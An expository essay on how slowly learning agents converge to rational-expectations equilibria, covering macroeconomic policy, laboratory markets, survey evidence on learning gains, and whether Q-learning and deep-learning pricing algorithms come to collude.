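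So a single forecaster has a reason to take larger steps, but only to keep up with the other forecasters, not to reach the equilibrium. Larger steps modestly reduce the typical forecast error, from 1.17 to 1.02, including the unpredictable part of the dividend. After 10,000 periods, switching would reduce it only from 1.07 to 1.00.

If all buyers did use 10/t, none of them would have a reason to switch back. Their shared forecast F would equal the average past dividend divided by 0.1, so the average dividend would be 0.1F. Someone who knew exactly how the market works would predict the next price as the average dividend plus 0.9F, which is also F. Getting all buyers to adopt 10/t in the first place is harder, because early adopters gain little and buyers can't discover b by watching how prices respond to their own forecasts.

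### What a central bank can change

A central bank can lower b for everyone at once. Ferrero (2004), in *Monetary Policy and the Transition to Rational Expectations*, found that a bank speeds up convergence by reacting strongly to the inflation people expect. Ferrero also evaluated policies by their effects during the transition and concluded that fast convergence is not always suitable. A follow-up paper, *Monetary policy, learning and the speed of convergence* (2007), uses the Euler-equation approach, as Christiano and colleagues note. The two approaches give widely different estimates of how long learning takes, but a firmer response to inflation shortens it in both.

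A low b also helps when economists are unsure how people learn. Christev and Slobodyan (2013), in *Learnability of E–Stable Equilibria*, point out that E-stability guarantees convergence for recursive least squares but not for every similar rule. One alternative, stochastic gradient learning, does not divide by R, the running average of the squared regressors, so each coefficient adjusts at a speed that depends on the size of its variable.

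This can turn convergence into divergence. Suppose people forecast with two uncorrelated variables. Raising the first coefficient by 1 changes the two true coefficients by 1.5 and 1, and raising the second by 1 changes them by −1 and 0.3. The eigenvalues of this response have a real part of 0.9, so least-squares learners converge, though slowly. The first coefficient would move away from equilibrium on its own, and only the adjustment of the second brings it back. If the first variable has a mean square of 1 and the second a mean square of 0.5, gradient learners adjust the second coefficient half as fast, which is too slow to stabilize the first, so their beliefs spiral away from the equilibrium.

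Christev and Slobodyan found that equilibria to which least-squares learners converge faster can also be learned with gradient rules. They propose using this to choose among E-stable equilibria. A value of b close to 1 therefore means that convergence is slow and that a small change in how people learn might prevent it altogether.

### Slow learning about a fact that nobody can change

Beliefs can also converge slowly when they have no influence on the thing people are trying to learn. In 1993 the economist Xavier Vives studied firms that learn about an unknown cost parameter from market prices. Each firm has some private information, and prices reveal part of what the others know, with noise from random demand.

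As public information accumulates, firms rely less on their private information. Their decisions then reveal less of it, so each new price adds less public information than the last. If the precision of public information is P, the weight that firms put on their private information falls roughly like 1/P. The precision that a new price adds depends on the square of that weight, so P grows by an amount proportional to 1/P² each period. After t periods, P has grown like t^(1/3), and the typical error has shrunk like t^(−1/6). Halving the error therefore takes 64 times as many observations, compared with four times as many for independent evidence.

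Firms' beliefs do not affect the cost parameter, so self-fulfilling beliefs do not cause this delay. The delay occurs even though the firms are fully rational and use Bayes' rule correctly. Christiano and colleagues quote Vives's conclusion that in a changing world "'slow' convergence may mean no convergence".

### What people do in laboratory markets

The two markets with an equilibrium price of 60 come from an experiment at the University of Amsterdam in 2003, which Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2004) describe in *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems*. They divided 78 participants into 13 markets of six, some with negative feedback and some with positive. Participants predicted the price in each round and earned money for accuracy. Their average prediction helped determine the price.

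*Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback* (Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues, 2009) concludes that the direction of the feedback largely determines how a market behaves when prices depend on participants' predictions. In the experiment, prices quickly settled at the equilibrium under negative feedback but tended to oscillate slowly around it under positive feedback. Participants in the same positive-feedback market made very similar predictions, so their mistakes reinforced one another instead of averaging out.

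Christiano and colleagues cite these experiments as support for the kind of learning model they use. The results do support the claim that positive feedback delays convergence, but they fit less well with averaging over all past prices, which would have moved forecasts from 50 to only 51.55 in 50 rounds, without oscillation.

Following trends would produce something closer to what happened. If everyone expects the last price change to repeat, positive feedback of 20/21 makes the price swing around 60 in cycles of about 29 rounds, each about half as large as the one before. With negative feedback, the same rule more than doubles the price's distance from 60 every round. Participants who tried it there would soon see it fail, whereas in the positive market the price would keep moving the way they predicted. The feedback thus affects which forecasting rules people keep using, as well as how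 fast a given rule converges.

Stronger positive feedback also slows convergence. *Positive expectations feedback experiments and number guessing games* (Sonnemans and Tuinstra, 2008) contrasts these markets, where convergence is very slow if it happens at all, with guessing games, where it is usually quick. In a typical guessing game, players try to name two thirds of the average guess, so b is 0.67, compared with 0.95 in the markets. For people who average past outcomes, the two-thirds formula gives 27 rounds in the guessing game and 10 billion in the markets.

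Small group size does not seem to explain the failure to converge. In later asset-market experiments, participants coordinated on bubbles even in groups of up to 100. Many learning rules converge in the same kind of market, so the theory may overstate both how likely people are to reach the equilibrium in these markets and how quickly they reach it.

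## What follows if agents are still learning when the world changes?

Whether slow learning matters depends on how long beliefs take to approach an equilibrium and how long that equilibrium lasts. Suppose a central bank keeps one policy rule for ten years, or 40 quarters. In the simple New Keynesian model, beliefs close two thirds of the gap to equilibrium in 24 quarters if the bank responds strongly to inflation, but in 2,343 quarters under the standard response. Rational expectations would describe the later years fairly well under the strong response, but none of the ten years under the standard one.

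The mismatch is greatest when the interest rate is stuck at zero. In Christiano and colleagues' example, people suddenly become more patient and want to save more, which pushes the rate to zero. The episode lasts five quarters on average, but in their simulation beliefs still have not reached the equilibrium after 10,000 quarters. The probability that an episode lasts that long is about 10^−969.

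The table applies the noiseless recursion from earlier sections to this case, where b is 0.92. The last row shows how people would learn about something their beliefs did not affect.

| How people update | Gap left after 5 quarters | Gap left after 10,000 quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Old beliefs count as one observation, b = 0.92 | 89% | 49% |
| Old beliefs count as 100 observations, b = 0.92 | 99.6% | 69% |
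| Constant step of 0.02, b = 0.92 | 99% | Almost none |
| Old beliefs count as one observation, b = 0 | 17% | 0.01% |

Christiano and colleagues use the assumption in the first row. They argue that an unprecedented shock would make people very unsure of what they knew before, so old beliefs should carry little weight. Even though this favours fast learning, people close only about a tenth of the gap before a typical episode ends. A constant step does much better over 10,000 quarters but worse over five.

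### Government spending and promises at a zero interest rate

Economists who assume rational expectations find that some policies are unusually powerful when the interest rate is zero. Christiano and colleagues tested two of these policies in a model with sticky prices and flexible wages.

In the first experiment, the government raises its purchases by 5%, or 1% of normal output, for as long as the episode lasts. Under rational expectations, output rises by 3.95 times the extra spending. The spending raises inflation, and people expect inflation to stay higher until the episode ends. The nominal interest rate doesn't move, so higher expected inflation lowers the real rate. People therefore consume more now, which raises inflation further.

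When people are still learning, the multiplier stays close to 1 throughout the 20 quarters shown. They forecast inflation largely from past data, so the extra spending hardly changes what they expect. The real rate falls only slightly, and consumption barely responds.

In the linear market from earlier, where price = a + b × forecast, a high b both increases the effect of a change under rational expectations and slows learning, so a large effect tends to go with slow learning. If a rises by 1, the price rises by 1 before forecasts adjust and by 1/(1 − b) once everyone expects the new equilibrium. With b = 0.9, the price eventually rises by 10, but after five forecast updates with steps of 1/2, 1/3 and so on, it has risen by only 2.2.

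The second experiment is forward guidance, a promise about future interest rates. The central bank commits to keeping the rate at zero for one quarter after the shock has passed. Under rational expectations, people foresee higher inflation and consumption in that quarter, which raises expected inflation throughout the episode. Models of this kind even imply that a promise about the distant future can work nearly as well as a rate change today, a result economists call the forward guidance puzzle.

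When people are still learning, the promise changes very little, so the puzzle disappears. People know what will happen in the quarter when the shock ends, but the direct effect on that quarter is small. They forecast the earlier quarters mostly from experience, which the promise has not changed.

Slow learning weakens the remedy for a slump, but it also makes the slump milder. People enter it expecting normal times, so consumption and inflation fall much less than they do under rational expectations.

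The results depend heavily on how the model treats announcements. A household that heard about a spending programme might raise its inflation forecast by reasoning about the programme, without waiting for data, but the model largely excludes this. Christiano and colleagues mention work by Stefano Eusepi in which central bank communication matters a good deal for learners when the interest rate is zero. The experiments show that the large multiplier comes from an immediate change in expectations, but they are weaker evidence that the true multiplier is 1.

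### The case for keeping rational expectations

A forecasting rule estimated under one policy may fail under another, because people change how they forecast when policy changes. This is the Lucas critique, named after economist Robert Lucas. Assuming rational expectations addresses this without adding parameters, because beliefs then change automatically with the policy. In 1978, Lucas also asked whether people using sensible rules of thumb would eventually behave as the theory describes. The convergence theorems suggest that they can if the equilibrium is E-stable.

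But the theorems assume that policy stays the same while people learn, and the critique is about what happens when it changes. QuantEcon's *1993 Prospects for Bounded Rationality in Macroeconomics* recounts a related difficulty that Thomas Sargent pointed out in his 1993 book *Bounded Rationality in Macroeconomics*. Comparing rational expectations equilibria under two policies is itself inconsistent with rational expectations, because people who knew the probabilities would have allowed for the change beforehand.

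QuantEcon describes how Margaret Bray and David Kreps instead put the learning inside the equilibrium. Their construction starts with producers who average past prices, then replaces them with producers who know that the market consists of averagers. The new producers' better forecasts change how prices move, so they must revise their forecasting rule again, and so on. In the limit, people still learn facts "within" the equilibrium but have nothing left to learn "about" it. This removes the slow convergence studied here, but only by assuming that everyone knows how everyone else learns, which is even more than Muth's producers had to know.

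### Learning as a way to choose among equilibria

Sargent did not accept either rational expectations during a transition or the learning models meant to replace it. In the closing chapter of his book, QuantEcon's *Applications*, he objected that modellers must decide what people know in advance, what they have to learn and how they learn it, and the results are sensitive to these choices. The learning tasks in these models are also far simpler than those that firms and households face, and the environments are more stable. Few results on the speed of learning were available, and there was almost no empirical evidence. He still liked learning rules as a way to choose among multiple equilibria.

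His strongest example is an economy in which the government prints money to cover a deficit. People live for two periods, receiving 6 goods when young and 1 when old, and save by holding money. The deficit is 1 good per young person. Someone who expects prices to multiply by β between the two periods saves (6 − β)/2. If everyone holds that belief, prices actually multiply by

T(β) = saving / (saving − deficit) = (6 − β)/(4 − β).

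The two sides are equal at β = 2 and β = 3, so prices double each period in one equilibrium and triple in the other. The feedback coefficient is the slope of T, 2/(4 − β)². It equals 0.5 at the low-inflation equilibrium and 2 at the high one, so least-squares learners can settle only at the low one.

Inflation moves in the opposite direction under perfect foresight. If people always predict next period's inflation correctly, inflation β must follow the rule β_next = 5 − 6/β. Starting from 2.1, it rises to 2.14 and then 2.20 on its way to 3. QuantEcon's *Adaptive Agents in an Overlapping Generations Monetary Economy* reports that when Ramon Marimon and Shyam Sunder ran this economy as a laboratory experiment, the paid participants behaved like the learners.

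Sargent admitted in a footnote that it is inconsistent to doubt how learning moves an economy but trust where it leads. He added that he liked the equilibria that learning selects partly because they already seemed sensible to him. The inconsistency is less serious in this example than it sounds, because which equilibrium learning selects does not depend on how fast people learn. According to QuantEcon, learners with any constant gain under 2 return to the low-inflation equilibrium after a small disturbance, whereas no constant gain brings them back to the high-inflation one.

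Learning selects an equilibrium less reliably in other models. In a model with two currencies, the exchange rate that learners reach depends on where they start and how the modeller tunes their rule. In a model of how goods come to serve as money, artificial agents settled on a pattern of trade that is not an equilibrium. Even when learning reliably selects an equilibrium, we know only where the economy is heading, not how soon it will get there. In the inflation example, b is 0.5, so the two-thirds formula gives nine updates. But when b is 0.92, an economy can move toward the selected equilibrium throughout its history without getting close to it.

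### Prices that nobody can compute

Sargent had doubts about learning rules, but Moll doubts the benchmark itself, at least for economies in which households differ. Future interest rates there depend on the whole distribution of wealth, so a rational mortgage borrower has to forecast that distribution. If the distribution is a list of 100,000 numbers, a borrower who cares about only two prices still has to track all 100,000, because today's prices alone are not enough to predict tomorrow's.

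Economists struggle to solve this problem even with powerful computers, so Moll finds it implausible that households solve it. He would keep the assumptions that people pursue their goals sensibly, that markets clear and that people understand the risks to their own income. He would drop only rational expectations about prices and let people forecast prices directly.

Moll sets three tests for any alternative to rational expectations. It should make the model easier to solve, match the evidence on what people expect, and let beliefs respond when policy changes. The first test excludes several popular theories of biased beliefs. In one of them, people shrink the rational forecast towards a default value, which requires computing the rational forecast first.

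*Mean Field Games without Rational Expectations* (Moll and Ryzhik, 2025) shows mathematically how to replace rational expectations. At each date, people hold some belief about how prices will move and choose the best plan given that belief. Their choices determine today's prices and tomorrow's distribution of wealth. Economists call the outcome a temporary equilibrium, because markets clear even though beliefs may be wrong. If people then revise their beliefs in response to the new prices, the model becomes one of learning, in which nobody has to forecast the distribution of wealth.

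Defenders of rational expectations can reply that an unrealistic assumption can still predict well. The structural reinforcement learning results described earlier partly support them, since households that looked only at prices came close to the rational expectations outcome in the Krusell–Smith model. Moll's argument is strongest for financial crises and other large disturbances, where simple forecasts could go badly wrong and economists have the most trouble computing the rational benchmark.

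The other objection is that there are too many alternatives to rational expectations. Sargent called these alternatives a wilderness. QuantEcon's *A Peculiar Definition of Bounded Rationality* explains that a researcher who gives up a commonly understood environment must replace it with something, and many replacements are plausible. Moll's tests narrow the choices but don't identify a single best one, and he calls his case for the candidates speculative.

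### Other places where learning can stop

A small example shows how people with a simple forecasting model can settle in a restricted perceptions equilibrium, where their forecasts are the best their model allows.

Take a market in which price = 0.5 × forecast + supply conditions, measured as deviations from long-run levels. Half of each period's supply conditions carry over to the next, and a fresh shock is added. The best forecast would use last period's supply conditions, but producers look only at last period's price and forecast c times that price. When they do, a regression of each price on the one before gives

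T(c) = (0.5c + 0.5)/(1 + 0.25c).

This equals c when c is about 0.73. Producers who run the regression then find no reason to change c. The variance of their errors is only 3.5% higher than it would be if they used all the information, so the mistake does them little harm and is hard to notice. They also converge to this value quickly, since the slope of T there is only 0.27. Fast convergence therefore doesn't guarantee that people have reached rational expectations. If policy changed how strongly prices respond to forecasts, c would change too, so beliefs of this kind can still respond to policy, as Moll's third test requires.

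In a self-confirming equilibrium, beliefs agree with everything people observe but may be wrong about what would happen if they acted differently. The standard example is a government that misunderstands the relation between inflation and unemployment. QuantEcon gives the model, which Christopher Sims and Heetaik Chung studied. Only surprise inflation lowers unemployment:

unemployment = U* − θ × (inflation − expected inflation) + noise.

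The public correctly expects whatever inflation the government plans. The government doesn't know that expectations matter and fits a straight line to data on inflation and unemployment. It then plans the inflation rate that minimises the average of unemployment squared plus inflation squared.

Let U* be 5 and θ be 1. If planned inflation is steady at 5%, all the variation in the data comes from surprises, and the fitted line is unemployment = 10 − inflation. On this line, the best choice is 5% inflation, which comes with the 5% unemployment that the government observes. Zero planned inflation would bring the same unemployment, but the government never tries it. A government that weights all past data equally converges to this equilibrium.

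### Learning that never ends

A learner who suspects that the world keeps changing should not let the step size shrink to zero. Suppose the quantity to be forecast drifts at random, with independent normal changes of variance q, and observations contain normal noise of variance σ². The best step size then settles at the value of α that solves

α²/(1 − α) = q/σ².

A small α is close to the standard deviation of the drift divided by that of the noise. Someone who uses a constant gain of 0.05 therefore behaves as if the quantity typically drifts each period by about a twentieth of the noise's standard deviation.

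*Generalized Stochastic Gradient Learning* (Evans, Honkapohja and Williams, 2005) extends this argument to forecasts with several coefficients. It shows that a suitable constant-gain rule approximates Bayesian learning when coefficients drift. It also justifies this kind of rule without assuming that people believe in drift. The rule predicts well across a range of models, so it suits people who are unsure that their own model is right.

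A learner with a constant gain can track a changing equilibrium, but feedback slows the tracking. If the equilibrium moves, a learner with a gain of 0.05 closes two thirds of the gap in 21 periods when b is 0 and in 219 when b is 0.9. A constant gain also keeps beliefs from ever settling. In the earlier share market, where dividends average 1 and the equilibrium price is 10, buyers with a gain of 0.05 hold forecasts that vary around 10 with a standard deviation of 0.5. A deviation takes about 138 periods to shrink by half, so the share can stay overpriced or underpriced for a long time even though nothing about its dividends has changed. Buyers who suspect that average prices drift are right, because their own learning causes the drift. Moll points to a housing model by the economist Margaret Jacobson that uses a related form of learning to study the 2000s American housing boom.

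A constant gain can also move an economy away from a self-confirming equilibrium. Suppose chance events lead the government in the Phillips curve example to vary its planned inflation. Planned inflation has no effect on unemployment, so the fitted line becomes flatter. If planned inflation has recently varied as much as surprises have, the estimated slope is −0.5 instead of −1, and the government lowers its plan from 5% to 3%. This change adds to the variation in planned inflation, which flattens the line further, and inflation falls towards zero.

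Once inflation has been low and steady for a while, a government that discounts old data forgets this evidence. Surprises again account for most of the variation, the slope returns to −1, and inflation gradually climbs back. Inflation therefore repeatedly falls fast and rises slowly, a pattern that an economist who studied only the equilibrium would miss. Researchers first saw these escapes in simulations. QuantEcon credits In-Koo Cho, Noah Williams and Sargent with working out, in 2002, the most likely escape path and how often escapes occur.

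The theory doesn't specify the gain, so a modeller can produce many different histories by choosing it. The theory's defenders reply that the gain can be estimated. With a constant gain, beliefs keep moving and every new observation adds some information about how people learned, whereas with steps of 1/t, beliefs stop moving and later data add almost none.

### Evidence on how fast people update

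However, it takes many observations to estimate the gain from prices. QuantEcon simulated a market with b = 0.7 and a true gain of 0.05, then tested whether an econometrician could reject a gain of 0.08 at the 5% level. With 500 observations, the test rejected 0.08 in none of 20 samples. With 5,000 observations it did so in 60% of samples, and with 50,000 in all of them. If the observations are quarterly, 500 of them span 125 years, so an econometrician is unlikely to be able to identify the gain from price data alone.

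Surveys help because they record beliefs directly. *New Frontiers in Heterogeneous Agent Macroeconomics* (Moll, 2026) draws on a study by Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel, who used 57 years of answers to the Michigan survey of American consumers. Young people revised their inflation forecasts more after a surprise than older people did, as expected if people learn mainly from inflation they have lived through. Malmendier and Nagel estimated a gain of about three divided by a person's age in quarters, which is 0.030 at age 25 and 0.012 at age 65.

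Each person's gain falls with age, but new generations keep replacing old ones, so the average gain never reaches zero and learning never ends. Averaged evenly over ages 25 to 75, the gain is about 0.017. In 2007, Fabio Milani got a similar figure, about 0.018, by fitting a constant-gain model to American macroeconomic data. If everyone in the simple New Keynesian model used a gain of 0.017, closing two thirds of the gap would still take about a century.

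Direct evidence on beliefs can also overturn estimates made without it. In 2006 Sargent, Williams and Tao Zha explained the rise and fall of American inflation using a model in which the government kept re-estimating its Phillips curve, but the beliefs the model implied for the government were implausibly volatile. Giacomo Carboni and Martin Ellison later required those beliefs to match the Federal Reserve's own forecasts. This cut the estimated variance of the drift in one coefficient by a factor of about fifty, and the model could still account for the inflation.

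In surveys, average forecasts respond too little to news, yet individual forecasts respond too much. *Adaptive expectations and reaction to information* (2026) combines adaptive expectations, a form of constant-gain learning, with noisy private signals. For some parameter values, the model reproduces both patterns, along with measures of extrapolation and delayed overshooting. Constant-gain learning is therefore compatible with the evidence, although other theories may be too.

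Some of the measured disagreement may come from uncertainty about how to answer. Moll notes that people who are unsure tend to give probabilities too close to 50%. As a result, they seem to fear high inflation when asked for the chance that it will exceed 10%, but seem to expect little inflation when asked for the chance that it will exceed zero.

### Solving a model and describing a person

Economists also use learning rules just to find an equilibrium. Slow convergence then only wastes computing time. They can take larger steps, restart from a better guess or simulate many histories at once, as long as the final answer satisfies the equilibrium conditions.

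In the early 1990s, Randall Wright looked for the shares of different types of trader at which all types did equally well, by letting successful types become more common. At each step he gave the simulated traders exact long-run payoffs, which they could have learned only over very long histories. Sargent observed that this made the path to the solution meaningless as a description of change in real time, but did not make the solution wrong.

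It is essential to check the answer because a learning rule can stop at a wrong one, as it did for the artificial agents in the model of goods serving as money. QuantEcon reports that a different algorithm reached the true equilibrium of that model in 25 of 30 runs. Someone using the algorithm only to solve the model can discard the other five runs as failures, but if it were meant to describe people, those runs would imply that some economies don't reach the true equilibrium.

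When a learning rule describes people, surveys and experiments can show that its step size is wrong. If the rule converges slowly, it implies that forecasts will keep missing in the same direction, that promises about policy will have weak effects, and that people will hold outdated beliefs for years after a change of regime. An economist who speeds up the rule for convenience changes all of these predictions.

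Moll's 2026 lecture separates learning algorithms used to solve models from those used to describe how people learn. Structural reinforcement learning now solves the Huggett model in about 46 seconds and the HANK model in about four minutes, but he stresses that the economist does the learning, not the households. To describe human learning, he would model people as updating continuously as they live through events, giving extra weight to their own experience, and using some understanding of how the world works.

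## What happens when learning agents are each other's environment?

No single forecaster moves the price in a large market, but when only two firms compete, each firm's price affects the other's profit. If both firms use software that learns what to charge, each program's environment consists largely of the other program, which is also learning. Economists have studied this case closely because such programs might learn to keep prices high without any agreement between the firms, and competition law mostly targets explicit agreements.

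### Why a learning rival is a moving target

*Artificial Collusion* (Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) uses a small version of the problem. In every period, two firms each choose between a low, competitive price and a high price that maximises their joint profit. The table shows one firm's profit per period.

| | Rival charges low | Rival charges high |
|---|---|---|
| Charge low | 0.223 | 0.368 |
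| Charge high | 0.118 | 0.338 |

Within a single period, the low price always earns more. The high price can pay only if the rival's later prices depend on it.

With a discount factor of 0.95 and a rival that picks its price at random, always charging low is worth 5.9 and always charging high is worth 4.6. Suppose the rival instead follows a rule called win-stay, lose-shift, charging high if both firms charged the same price last time and low otherwise. If both firms have just charged high, continuing to do so is worth 6.8, while switching to the low price for good is worth 5.9.

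The right answer for a Q-learner therefore changes from low to high as its rival gradually moves from random prices to this rule. The convergence theorems for Q-learning assume that the same action in the same state always leads to the same distribution of rewards and next states. Here that distribution depends on the rival's estimates, which keep changing, so early experience reflects behaviour that the rival has since abandoned.

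Ljung's method could be applied to the two learners' estimates combined into a single list. But the average targets jump whenever either firm's preferred price changes and shift as the firms experiment less, and the path is not guaranteed to end at a resting point. Researchers have therefore relied mainly on simulations.

### Two Q-learners in a pricing game

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) studies two Q-learning algorithms that set prices for similar products, each costing 1 to make. The competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.93. Each algorithm chooses from 15 prices, ranging from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. Its state consists of both firms' last prices, so it has 225 states and 3,375 values to estimate.

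The step size α is constant within a run, and the researchers tried 100 values between 0.025 and 0.25. In period t, each algorithm picks a random price with probability e^(−βt) and otherwise picks the price with the highest estimated value. The researchers also tried 100 values of β, up to 0.00002, and ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of α and β.

A run counts as converged when each algorithm's preferred price in every state has stayed the same for 100,000 periods. Prices may still vary after that, and in the main experiment about a third of runs ended in a repeating cycle. *Autonomous algorithmic collusion* reports that when firms take turns to move, cycles become more common as the number of possible prices grows.

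Nearly all runs converged. They took 850,000 periods on average with α = 0.125 and β = 0.00001, and from 400,000 to several million with other settings. The step size never shrinks, so the t^(−(1−b)) law does not explain this delay, much of which comes from exploration. With β = 0.00001, each algorithm still picks a random price 37% of the time after 100,000 periods (the paper gives 14%), so its rival faces a very erratic environment.

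By the end of a run, the algorithms have almost stopped exploring. Between periods 750,000 and 850,000, each makes only about 35 random choices, although it has 3,375 values to estimate. This lack of exploration is partly why their preferred prices stop changing.

Across the settings, the algorithms earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit that monopoly pricing would bring. When the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price for one period, the other cut its price too, and both then returned to their old prices over several periods. Economists use the word collusion only for high prices that firms support with punishments like this. When the algorithms gave little weight to future profit, with a discount factor of 0.35, the share of extra profit fell to 16%.

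850,000 periods last 97 years if firms reprice every hour and about 2,300 years if they reprice every day. The stability check alone takes 11 years of hourly prices or 274 years of daily ones. Calvano and colleagues point out that profits start to rise long before convergence and that periods can be shorter than an hour. But even if firms repriced every minute, convergence would take 1.6 years, and a period has to be long enough for sales to respond.

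### Does collusion matter if it comes this late?

Den Boer and colleagues calculate that, with a discount factor of 0.95, the first 165 periods account for all but 0.1% of a firm's discounted profit. During those periods, the algorithms choose prices at random more than 99% of the time. Random choices from the 15 prices earn about half of the extra profit that monopoly pricing would bring over competitive pricing, because most of those prices are above the competitive one. If the list of prices were centred on the competitive price, random choices would earn over a fifth less than competitive pricing.

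This objection depends partly on the discount factor. A firm that applied a discount factor of 0.95 to every hour would be almost indifferent to next week's profits, and few firms are that impatient. But den Boer and colleagues found that in their two-price game, the share of runs that end in a collusive equilibrium falls to zero as the discount factor approaches 1. They suggest this happens because the true values become so large that exploration ends before the estimates can reach them.

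That explanation fits how any learner that bootstraps behaves. Calvano and colleagues calculate that after about 20 visits, an estimate's starting value makes up only 3% of it. This figure includes only the starting value's direct weight, not the other starting values that enter through the targets. With a step size of 0.15 and a discount factor of 0.95, an error shared by all the estimates shrinks by only 0.75% per visit, so 86% of it remains after 20 visits. A shared error does not change which price looks best, so it may not be the whole explanation.

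There is another reason for the delay in the two-price game, for which Den Boer and colleagues worked out every equilibrium at each fixed rate of exploration. Always charging low is an equilibrium at every exploration rate. Win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium only if each firm explores less than 29% of the time, because a rival that often prices at random cannot reliably reward a high price. Grim trigger, in which firms charge high until someone charges low and then charge low forever, is an equilibrium only if the rate is below 52%.

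With β = 0.0001, exploration falls below 52% at about period 6,600 and below 29% at about period 12,300. Before then, no collusive equilibrium exists. Afterwards, both algorithms usually have to try the high price in the same period by chance to reach one. The probability of this is 2% per period at first but below 0.01% by period 40,000. Of 1,000 runs, 41% ended in win-stay, lose-shift, 6% in one of the other two equilibria, and 53% in pairs of strategies that were not equilibria. When exploration faded ten times as quickly, which sped up learning, the share of collusive runs dropped from 46% to 16%.

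Den Boer and colleagues also doubt that a firm would choose Q-learning. They compared it with Exp3, a standard rule that gradually favours prices that have earned more. With a discount factor of 0.9999, two Q-learners each earned 49% of the extra monopoly profit. If one firm switched to Exp3, it earned 62% and its rival earned 26%. If both switched, each earned 37%. The choice of algorithm is therefore a prisoner's dilemma. However, the Q-learners were still choosing prices at random at least 71% of the time throughout the period that mattered for profit, so the result does not show that Exp3 would beat a Q-learner that had already learned to collude.

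The journal version of *Artificial Collusion* adds that the two firms start at the same time with the same settings and the same list of prices, which suggests that they would need an explicit agreement to set this up.

### Learning about prices that nobody charged

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022) changed what the algorithms learn from each period. Two firms sell identical goods that cost 2 to make. Customers pay up to 10 and buy from the cheaper firm, or split equally if prices match. The algorithms care only about current profit and remember no past prices, so they cannot keep prices high by punishing price cuts.

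One version updates only the estimate for the price it charged. Every run had settled after about 4,600 periods, with a median price of 8.34. Another version also calculates what each of the other 99 prices would have earned against the rival's actual price and updates all the estimates. It settled at 2.13, an equilibrium price, after about 105 periods.

At a price of 8.34, each firm serves half the market and earns 3.17. If one firm charged one step less, it would win every customer and earn about 6.2. The first version does not learn this because its estimates for lower prices date from periods when the rival charged even less, and it never tries those prices again. Prices would stay at 8.34 forever, even though neither firm is choosing its best response.

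The second version is partly model-based, since it requires information about how demand depends on both prices. Much less information also helps. When the algorithms used only the fact that demand does not rise with price, the median was again 2.13, although some runs ended as high as 3.84.

The contrast is weaker when future profits count. In *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023) gave the algorithms a discount factor of 0.95 and a memory of the last prices. When the algorithms updated only the price charged, the median price reached 10, the monopoly level, after about four million periods. When they updated every price, the median was 6.25 after about 750,000 periods, still far above the highest competitive equilibrium of about 2.5. An algorithm that updates every price can calculate what an untried price would earn today, but not how the rival would respond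 tomorrow, so it still uses old estimates for that part of the target.

In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues reply that their results differ from those of Asker and colleagues because the algorithms explore differently. Asker and colleagues start every estimate above any possible profit, so each algorithm works through the prices mechanically until one earns at least its estimated profit. Calvano and colleagues maintain that with random exploration, algorithms that update one price at a time learn genuine collusion.

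Further tests by Asker and colleagues partly support this reply. In the game where only current profit counts, the median price was 8.0 with a little random exploration and 4.2 with a lot. Too little exploration therefore caused much of the high price in that game, but even heavy exploration did not bring the median down to 2.13.

### Can firms train their algorithms beforehand?

A firm could train its algorithm in a simulator, where a million periods take seconds, before using it in the market. DeepMind trained AlphaGo this way before it faced professional players. Calvano and colleagues note that skill at Go carries over to new opponents, but pricing algorithms have to coordinate, and different pairs may learn to do so in different ways.

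In a test that paired trained algorithms with new partners and switched off exploration, the share of extra profit fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered to somewhat below its old level in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Earlier training therefore speeds up learning with a new partner, but a tenth of the original 850,000 periods is still almost ten years if prices change hourly.

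Asker and colleagues found a similar loss. In a market where goods cost 2 to make, algorithms that updated only their estimate for the price they had charged reached an average price of 9.08 in training. When the researchers matched them with algorithms they had not trained with and turned off learning, the average over the first 10,000 periods was 4.7. If the algorithms kept learning, the average was between 4.8 and 6.3, depending on whether demand had changed since training.

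Den Boer and colleagues raise a more basic objection. The rules of Go are known, but a firm can learn how its customers respond to prices only by selling to them. A simulator built on a wrong demand curve would train the algorithm for the wrong market. Firms with years of sales records may have a good estimate of demand, so this objection matters most for new products and changing markets. Even with good records, a firm would not know how its rival's algorithm will behave.

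*Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) models a game in which each firm chooses a pretrained strategy and a rule for adapting it during play. The strategy may be competitive, naively cooperative or robustly collusive. The paper then examines which combinations of strategy and rule are good responses to the others. Some of the strategies are based on language models. Because a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about business and pricing, it does not start from arbitrary estimates as a Q-learner does. The number of periods it needs depends mainly on how soon it can work out what its rival is doing.

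### Faster learners

In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) used a deep-learning method called soft actor-critic to set prices in Calvano and colleagues' market. One neural network estimates the value of each price and another chooses prices. Both treat similar prices alike, so the algorithm also learns about nearby prices from a single observation. It explores more where the best price is less certain. It maximises average profit per period, so it needs no discount factor.

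The algorithm's prices always keep some randomness, so Frick could not wait for them to stop changing. Instead, he ran each of 100 simulations for 50,000 periods and studied the last 5,000. On average, the algorithms earned about 30% of the extra profit a monopoly would make, less than random pricing would have earned. In 36% of the tests, a firm that cut its price for one period gained nothing. When a cut did raise profit, the gain was usually a few hundredths of a percent or less.

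Another deep-learning method, proximal policy optimisation, was earning more than 80% of the extra monopoly profit after about 5,000 periods. It did this by charging high prices whatever its rival did, so the rival could have undercut it without being punished.

| Learner | Periods | Hourly prices | Daily prices | Where it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 850,000 | 97 years | 2,300 years | 70–90% of extra monopoly profit |
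| Every price updated, future profits count | 750,000 | 86 years | 2,100 years | Well above the competitive price |
| Soft actor-critic | 50,000 | 6 years | 137 years | About 30% of extra monopoly profit |
| Proximal policy optimisation | 5,000 | 7 months | 14 years | Over 80%, without punishments |
| Every price updated, only current profit counts | 105 | 4 days | 15 weeks | Competitive price |

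The learners in the table that finish learning within a year of hourly pricing either compete or set high prices that a rival could exploit. Soft actor-critic sometimes learns to punish price cuts, but it takes years.

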